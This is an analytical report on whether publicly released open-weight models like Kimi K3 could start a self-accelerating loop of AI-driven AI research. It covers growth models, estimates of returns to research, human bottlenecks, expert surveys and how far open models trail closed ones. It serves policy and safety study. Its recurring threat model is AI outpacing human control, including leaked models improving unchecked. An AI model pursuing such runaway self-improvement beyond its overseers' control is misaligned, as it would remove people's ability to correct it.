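# Can public near-frontier AI models start a feedback loop of automated AI research?

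## The question and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Some of the strongest models of 2026 are open-weight. AI systems are also doing a growing share of the work of building AI, and some researchers think this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. Leading laboratories are now discussing limits on training new models, partly to avoid that outcome. Such limits would not affect models that people have already downloaded, so their effectiveness depends partly on whether those models are strong enough to start an explosion.

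### What a download contains

A large language model is a collection of numbers called weights, which hold most of what the model has learned. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes them as dials: during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system predicts text well. The large American laboratories keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access, so customers can send text and get text back but never hold the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a strict definition that requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. "Open source"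 is a stricter term. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example of what a downloader gets. The company published the weights late on July 27, 2026, with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The three pieces are a library for communication between chips, a fast routine for the model's attention mechanism, and a system of sandboxes in which AI agents can practise. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at each step.

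Moonshot published its method for collecting K3's training data but not the data itself, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes, so nobody outside the company can rebuild K3 from scratch. An organisation with only the weights can continue training the model, but according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026) it cannot easily rebuild the model on a different mixture of data, change the objective of the first training stage, or try another architecture. Much of the progress in AI comes from experiments of that kind.

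Anyone who downloads K3 also needs the chips to run it. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), but fewer will do. On Moonshot AI's page for the model, one user reported running it on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, at about 17 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single request and about 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests. That is beyond a home computer but within reach of a company or a university group. Downloading K3 also gives no right to its successors. Moonshot could stop publishing weights at any time, though it did publish those of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

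A release cannot be undone because weights are ordinary files that anyone can copy. A third party's complete copy of K3 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, comes to 118 files and 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. If Moonshot deleted its own copy, that one would remain, along with an unknown number of private copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also cannot enforce repairs or safeguards, since a downloader can ignore an update or train a safety feature away.

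Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, cover misuse and accidents in detail. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They therefore leave out most of the question of whether a public model could set off a runaway research process.

"Frontier" here means the most capable models at a given time. Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, so the frontier inside the laboratories can be ahead of the one the public sees. Where the difference matters, the text specifies which is meant. A near-frontier model matches what the best closed models could do some months earlier. K3 is near-frontier by Moonshot AI's own account. At launch, the company ranked it behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6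 Sol. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. The Safety Report estimates this lag at less than a year.

### Helping, improving once, and looping

AI researchers choose a question and form a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it, write the code and gather the data, run the training while watching for crashes, and then judge the results and decide what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assigns choosing, designing and judging mostly to research scientists, and coding and running mostly to research engineers. Somebody also has to decide which experiments get the scarce computing time.

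AI research automation means AI systems doing this work, from a small part of it to all of it. Toner and colleagues use the term for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. That definition is reasonable for a workshop, but it groups a coding assistant with a fully automated laboratory. The term covers three quite different things.

*AI that helps researchers.* Moonshot AI says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Kernels are the small programs that do a model's heavy arithmetic on a chip. This help made part of one project cheaper or quicker, but that alone does not imply that the next project will gain more.

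*AI that improves some system once.* Moonshot AI also reports that K3 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It reports that the compiler performs about as well as a widely used one, or better, on the benchmarks it supports. A better compiler can make every later training run cheaper, but the process ends there unless somebody spends the savings on a model that is better at finding the next gain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, puts most current work near this end. These systems refine their own answers or train on their own output, improve for a while and level off. The survey calls this "bounded self-refinement" and treats it as ordinary industrial practice, separate from open-ended self-improvement.

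*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a feedback loop as a process in which the improvements to AI from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a whole research system that includes the AI models, the training and testing of their successors, and possibly human researchers. A loop can therefore run through a company full of people, or in principle through a scattered community that shares weights and code, and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

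An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which progress also accelerates, for long enough to carry AI far past human ability. For example, if successive doublings of AI ability took twelve, nine and six months, an explosion would be under way for as long as the pattern held. If they took twelve, fifteen and twenty months, progress would be slowing, even if AI did all of the research and each system helped to build the next. The slowdown would occur because new improvements were getting harder to find faster than the researchers were getting better at finding them. Which of these happens depends on how much extra progress a given amount of extra research effort produces.

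The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and who coined the term "intelligence explosion." *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky later narrowed the concept to self-improvement that increases a system's ability to improve itself, rather than its performance at some task.

### The argument in premises

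With these terms in place, the case for limiting frontier training after near-frontier weights have spread runs as follows.

1. An accelerating loop starts only above some automation threshold, a level of ability at which AI can replace enough human research work.
2. Public models lie below that threshold, and nobody can raise them to it without frontier training.
3. Governments or laboratories can limit frontier training.

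Therefore limits on frontier training can prevent an intelligence explosion, even though near-frontier weights have spread.

"Threshold" in premise 1 can mean more than one thing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds. A laboratory reaches the first, for research automation, when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. AI crosses the second, which is closer to this report's question, when it can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), with little computation and at most the help of a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues add that AI may never cross the second threshold.

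Their definition of "little" computation, however, covers anything under 100 times what frontier developers use for training. A person with two rented servers has far less than the computation needed for even one frontier training run. So a model could pass this threshold in a giant data centre and still be useless for starting a loop to almost everyone who downloads it. The level of ability that sets off a loop probably depends on what other resources the user has.

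Premise 2 makes two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. K3 might be too weak as published but strong enough after a year of outside work. The premise also applies to a particular date. Public models could keep improving after that date under a limit that bound only the closed laboratories, because open-weight developers such as Moonshot train their own large models.

There is also a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion, because a limit on training does not stop a laboratory from using models it has already trained. If an unreleased model is already above the threshold, its owner could obey the limit and still use the model to develop better algorithms. The conclusion follows only if unreleased models are also below the threshold, or if the limit covers how laboratories use their existing models.

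### The rival view

The argument fails if a critic is right about any one of several objections. One is that we may already have passed the threshold. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies use their own best models to help build better ones, and that each new generation takes on tasks that people used to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) holds that weak recursive loops that still involve people are arguably already running. If such a loop is also accelerating, and if a model of K3's ability is enough to drive it, then the weights needed to drive it are already public and a limit on training would come too late. Both conditions are far from certain, and the existence of a loop doesn't establish either.

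Or there may be no sharp threshold. Toner and colleagues sketch a path on which AI first gives researchers a boost of perhaps 20%, then a tenfold and later a hundredfold boost as it takes over more of the work. On such a path, public models would contribute something at every level of ability, and a limit on training would slow progress without marking a level below which models are safe. This weakens premise 1 but doesn't quite refute it, since a smooth rise in ability can still pass a point at which progress begins to accelerate itself.

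The third possibility is that people can reach the threshold by starting from public weights and improving the model. They can train it further, give it a better scaffold (the software that supplies it with tools, memory and a working procedure) or let it compute for longer on each problem. Clymer and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which AI software leaks from a laboratory and keeps improving, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later. Publishing weights puts everyone in roughly the position of someone who stole them, although a thief might also get the training code and data.

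Some sceptics reject premise 1 from the opposite side because they doubt that any threshold exists. AI might automate much of the research and still run into diminishing returns, or into tasks that only people can do. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as a serious possibility that self-improvement will fizzle out, particularly if nobody finds a way to judge new systems as quickly as AI can produce them. In that case neither public weights nor anything else would start an explosion, so the limit would have no explosion to prevent.

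### What would count as evidence

The natural evidence for premise 1 is how much AI already speeds up research where it is strongest, and how progress has responded to extra research effort in the past. Both are hard to get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic has proposed a measure of the share of its AI research that AI performs, and has published an internal snapshot of it. The measure helps but does not settle premise 1, because AI could do nearly all of the work in a laboratory whose progress was slowing down.

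Toner and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that people on each side can explain away new evidence. When a model fails to operate a mouse and keyboard, one observer sees a basic limit while another sees poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. Whether Premise 1 is true may remain unclear until shortly before events settle it.

Premise 2 is easier to test. Researchers can compare open and closed models on the same research tasks, and they can record how far outsiders have improved a public model beyond its published ability. But a comparison shows only the models' relative positions. K3 could be slightly behind the best closed model while both were far below the threshold, or while both were above it. Researchers need an independent estimate of the threshold before they can use test scores to support or reject the premise.

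Premise 3 depends on what a limit would measure, who could check it, and whom it would bind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and that they cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Automated research would use those skills, and a developer could keep improving them without changing the measured loss.

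## When automated research speeds itself up, and when it fades

Premise 1 is that an accelerating loop starts only above some level of ability. The easiest way to see where that level might lie is to first consider an extreme case, with AI doing all the research on a fixed set of chips, and then add people back in. Even in the extreme case, the loop accelerates only if the supply of AI research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

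### A loop without people

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this race with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress fades even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both versions, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress fades only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the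 one before.

The general version needs two quantities. S is software efficiency, here the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed set of chips. I is cumulative research effort, meaning all the relevant work that anyone has done so far. A power law relates them:

S = I^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles when I doubles once. One doubling of S therefore requires I to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the running total grows by that factor every time, the new work in each doubling is also 2^(1/r) times the new work in the one before. If AI supplies all of the effort, in proportion to S, it works twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

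2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.3, each doubling takes 1.70 times as much work as the last, and a workforce of twice the size finishes it in about 15% less time. With r = 0.7, the work grows by a factor of 2.69 and each doubling takes about 35% longer. At exactly r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is steadily exponential. Starting from a doubling time of 12 months, the three cases look like this:

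| Doubling of S | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Total | 119 | 60 | 45 |

So software becomes 32 times as efficient in under four years at r = 1.3, and in almost ten years at r = 0.7.

The 12-month start is only for illustration. Forethought estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months. It guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because the chips that train a frontier model could then run millions of AI researchers. With a starting doubling time of one month and r = 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought considers this gain roughly comparable to what better software, better chips and higher spending together were then producing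 each year. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but even slowing progress could be alarmingly fast for a year or so.

At r = 1.3, the shrinking doubling times never add up to more than about 81 months, so the formula implies infinite software efficiency in just under seven years, which nobody expects. Forethought points out that r has to fall as software approaches the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, though it is unclear how far off that limit is. A more immediate problem, described by Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that real AI improves in steps, and each cycle of the loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into a year, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Progress can still be faster than exponential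 under those conditions, and Ord treats such growth as the default.

Ord also points out that the standard model includes growth in the number of AI copies doing research, but not improvement in each copy's ability. Ord therefore regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says the slowest step is currently probably training, which can take three months or more for a frontier model. Forethought expects training runs to get shorter as they become more efficient. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would in theory fit into 20 months. Davidson roughly estimates that retraining would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long, which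 would delay that outcome but not prevent it. Ord's argument is also more about how an explosion ends than whether one begins.

### Putting people back in

A high r is not enough for research to speed itself up. Davidson has estimated r for computer hardware at about 7 over its history (possibly an overestimate), far above any plausible requirement. Yet chips improved at a fairly steady pace for decades, because people did most of the research and better chips did not replace them. The condition r > 1 matters only once AI supplies the research effort, and AI currently supplies only part of it.

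Suppose AI does a share f of the work on a project, k times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the human part now takes 1 − f and the AI part takes f/k. The speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

which engineers know as Amdahl's law. With f = 0.5 and k = 10, the human half still takes 0.5 and AI finishes the other half in 0.05, so the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. With f = 0.9 the two parts take 0.1 and 0.09, and the speed-up is about 5.3. Making the AI faster again helps surprisingly little unless people have almost nothing left to do:

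| Share done by AI | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A weaker model can help a great deal without closing the loop. In the laboratory with f = 0.9 and k = 10, research goes 5.3 times as fast as it would without AI. If its software doubles in efficiency, its AI will work 20 times as fast as people, and the overall speed-up will rise by about 31%, to 6.9. But at r = 1.3 the next doubling takes 70% more work than the last, so even at the faster pace it takes about 30% longer. Progress slows down even though AI does nine-tenths of the work and r is comfortably above 1. If AI did only half of the work, the same improvement would raise the speed-up by about 5%. The laboratory could still keep up its pace by hiring people or buying chips, as laboratories do now, but the acceleration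 would not be coming from the loop.

Imagine that AI works 10 times as fast as people and then doubles its speed. By the same arithmetic, the next doubling takes no longer than the last if AI does at least about 98% of the work at r = 1.3, about 93% at r = 2, or about 88% at r = 3. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes longer even if AI does all the work.

Those figures hold f constant, which is probably too pessimistic, because better models usually take over new tasks as well as doing old ones faster. If f rose from 90% to 95% while AI's speed doubled from 10 to 20 times, the overall speed-up would rise from 5.3 to 10.3, a 95% increase. That is more than the 70% required at r = 1.3. So a loop could accelerate for some time before AI did everything, as long as each generation of models took over enough new work. It would stop accelerating if f then stayed at 95%.

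In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to be much better at some parts of model-building than at others. One of their examples is the efficiency of kernels, the small programs that Moonshot AI used K3 to optimise. If a kernel already uses 50% of what a chip can deliver, its efficiency can at most double. A second kind of spurt ends when one of two necessary processes becomes very cheap. The other process then accounts for nearly all of the cost, so further progress on the cheap one barely lowers the total.

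The automation threshold is therefore a range. The ability required depends on r, which nobody knows precisely, on f and k, which vary with the task and the number of chips the user has, and on whether new models are still taking over human work or have stalled. The same model could be above the threshold if r is 3 and well below it if r is 1.3. Near the bottom of the range, acceleration might also be temporary, so observing it would not prove that the loop could continue to an intelligence explosion.

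Cunningham and colleagues have tried to place the threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They find that a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency is worth about 6.5 points on the index. For a loop to hold its pace, those 6.5 points would also need to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or by roughly 15% per point. Since early 2025, the actual increase has been at most about 9% per point, even if one accepts the generous fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves.

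That puts AI below the threshold on average over the period, though it may have risen recently. The fourfold gain covers 16 points on the index. If all of it came from the last eight, each of those points would have been worth more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is becoming worth more, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

In the partial-automation formula, a speed-up multiplies the researchers a group already has. Ten people who work 5.3 times as fast do the work of 53, while the frontier companies employ thousands of researchers and can use AI too. Outsiders who download a public model could therefore get a great deal of help from it and still produce only as much as a small research group. The number of people would stop mattering only if AI could do practically all of the work, and then how much research a group could do would depend on its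 supply of chips.

### Estimating r from past progress

Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Its crudest estimate, which it warns readers to treat with particular caution, covers algorithms of every kind. The typical algorithm for large problems has improved by about 28% a year, while the American supply of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

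Forethought has more confidence in an estimate from image recognition. Epoch AI measured how much the computation needed to train a system to a given accuracy fell between 2012 and 2022. To approximate research effort, it counted the people who had published papers touching on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields, which Forethought considers less relevant to frontier AI, were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems.

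Forethought then adjusts the figures by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, and including them might double r. It also doesn't fully capture new abilities, which might double r again. That gives a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. But the data all come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, and a loop running on a fixed set of chips would not have that growth. Allowing for this lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2. If r were 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and if it were 2, each would take about 30% less time. Forethought puts the probability of an explosion driven by software alone at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can already do all of the research, the stock of chips stays fixed and people do not intervene.

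That is a reasonable summary of weak evidence, but the adjustments are about as large as the differences between most of the measured values. Someone who accepted all of Epoch's data but disagreed with Forethought about fixed hardware could easily get an estimate on the other side of r = 1.

Newer estimates have not settled whether r is above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. If the central values are right, Chan and colleagues calculate, software progress would be ten times as fast as now within about a year and a half of full automation. They use a slightly more detailed formula, which separates the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The averages they put into it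 imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is odd, because researchers working in parallel tend to duplicate each other's efforts, and the model Ord reviews rules it out. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration in about 23 months. The assumption therefore changes how soon the acceleration would come, but whether progress speeds up or fades still depends on whether r is above 1.

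The main criticism of all these estimates is that software and computing power grew together. Some of the best-known advances, such as the transformer architecture behind current language models, give large gains when developers train with a lot of computation but fairly small gains otherwise. Researchers may also have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale, and a loop with a fixed set of chips couldn't move to new scales. In both cases, past data would make r look higher than it would be in the loop.

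The estimates mostly concern the computation needed to *train* a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computation needed to *run* one. The two have sometimes improved together. For example, OpenAI found that the efficiency of image recognition systems doubled about every 16 months for training and every 15 for running. But nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for both. Counting authors also measures research effort only roughly, because it misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. And economists have tested these growth models on industries that grow by a few percent a year, which is much slower than the growth expected in an explosion.

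Some of the errors could mean that the true r is higher than estimated. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out fine-tuning and scaffolds, and that a more able researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews much of the same evidence, calls it inconclusive, and recommends preparing for the possibility that returns are high enough. The data make r > 1 plausible, and perhaps somewhat more likely than not before allowing for fixed hardware, but they can't support a much stronger conclusion.

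### Whether people remain the bottleneck

Many sceptics would doubt the loop even if r were high, because they expect some necessary part of research to stay human. They usually point to research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If people had to keep doing a tenth of the work, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good AI became at the rest. With a constant number of people, research effort would then level off while ideas kept getting harder to find. At r = 1.3, each doubling would eventually take 70% longer than the one before.

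There are decent reasons to expect research taste to be hard to automate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be the harder part. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. Two other participants thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that checking them was the hard part. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues argue that AI probably helps most where verifying a result takes few resources, as with making an existing model run faster, and least where it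 takes many, as with a new architecture.

One reply is that the cap may be very high. Forethought observes that if AI took over 95% of the tasks, the human researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort as they do now. Making research 20 times as fast would be an enormous change even if it later slowed down.

Another reply is that the human share need not stay fixed. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. The model is not evidence that automation will be that quick, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult. Research taste may not stay difficult to automate, since in some settings AI already predicts better than human experts which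 research ideas will work.

The bottleneck argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an explosion could begin while people still do a fixed tenth of the work. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a large but finite speed-up, and it gives little reason to think that the human share will stop shrinking at any particular level. If the argument is right, public models are also less worrying, because a small group that downloads one has few people with good research taste to do the work that AI cannot.

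### How researchers divide

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. In a smaller exercise in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) whether growth in effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Tripling is a much weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, though the deadline was also short.

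Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and compute was the most frequently mentioned constraint. A person can think an explosion unlikely and still worry about it a lot. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

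Researchers' views differed noticeably by employer. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said that they had watched earlier objections fail and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics said that people in their profession remember decades of broken promises and are rewarded for criticism, and one participant said that raising the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics noted that the companies have investors to impress. Because each side has so many reasons to lean the way it does, the split is poor evidence about who is right.

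The sample is also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, ten of whom they had found through professional contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the automation that leading companies have since reported, so some participants may have changed their minds.

Even people inside the companies disagreed about whether a threshold exists. One research scientist believed in a "bootstrapping level" that depends largely on whether a model can judge its own answers, and expected human time to stop limiting progress once models passed it. Another thought that self-improvement is already happening gradually, and that people are wrong to imagine somebody will one day switch it on.

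Participants also disagreed about whether the public would ever get access to models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did.

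## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

Premise 2 is that public models are below the automation threshold. Nobody has located that threshold precisely, but evaluators can measure how far public models trail closed ones, usually as a capability lag in months. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, largely because evaluators use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

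### Turning a score into months

An open-weight model's lag at release is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Ergo, an American open-weight model that Amazon released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

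An open-weight model's lag behind the best closed models is smallest on release day and grows by one day every day after that. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3, and K3 was 195 days behind when its successor's weights came out. So on a typical day, the best public model is further behind than it was on release day.

The lag also depends on how fast the closed frontier is moving. Suppose an open-weight model is 8 points behind the leader on some index:

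| Speed of the closed frontier | Lag for the same 8 points |
|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 8 months |
| 2 points a month | 4 months |
| 4 points a month | 2 months |

The open-weight model is equally far behind in ability in all three cases. A short lag can therefore mean that open-weight models are strong or that the best closed models are improving quickly, and the lag would mean little if the closed models stopped improving.

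The same conversion works for METR's measure of ability, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and arrives at a lag of about 4.4 months, with the task length of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. The ratio of task lengths is then

2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

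so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If their task length doubled every 11 months instead, the same ratio would correspond to a lag of 8.8 months.

### Two models, many answers

Several evaluators have measured the same two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks lags on the Intelligence Index, another scale from Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs a broader set of tests, with results for DeepSeek's model in CAISI (2026) and for Z.ai's in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

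| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | more than 7 months | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months | 6 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so those tests barely distinguished the two models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them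 afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad.

Open-weight models generally lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Public test questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. Epoch AI also sees evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, and thinks this is probably because open-weight developers optimise harder for public ones.

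CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fits ability scores to all the results, using a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Eight months of progress at the frontier can therefore make a large practical difference.

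Evaluators also treat near-ties differently. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, and by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

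The scores behind Epoch's estimate show how much such a rule can matter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so closed models passed K2.6's exact score five to eight months before its release. But the uncertainty range for K2.6's score runs from about 148 to 159, so it could easily be judged level with a newer closed model.

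An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering 2023 to October 2025, estimated an average lag of about three and a half months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Sometimes there was no lag, as when Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model at its release in July 2024. Raschka estimates that the same model was 71 days behind.

The lag could look longer than it is if evaluators set up open-weight models badly, so that they score lower than they should. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on rented chips and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. AISI did not tune its set-up for each open-weight model, and thinks its results slightly underestimate what these models can do.

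A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that open-weight models trail the best closed models on sale by four to eight months. Private tests point to the upper half of that range. Release-day figures of two or three months are accurate for the indices they come from, but they mostly reflect a new model's results on public tests in its first days.

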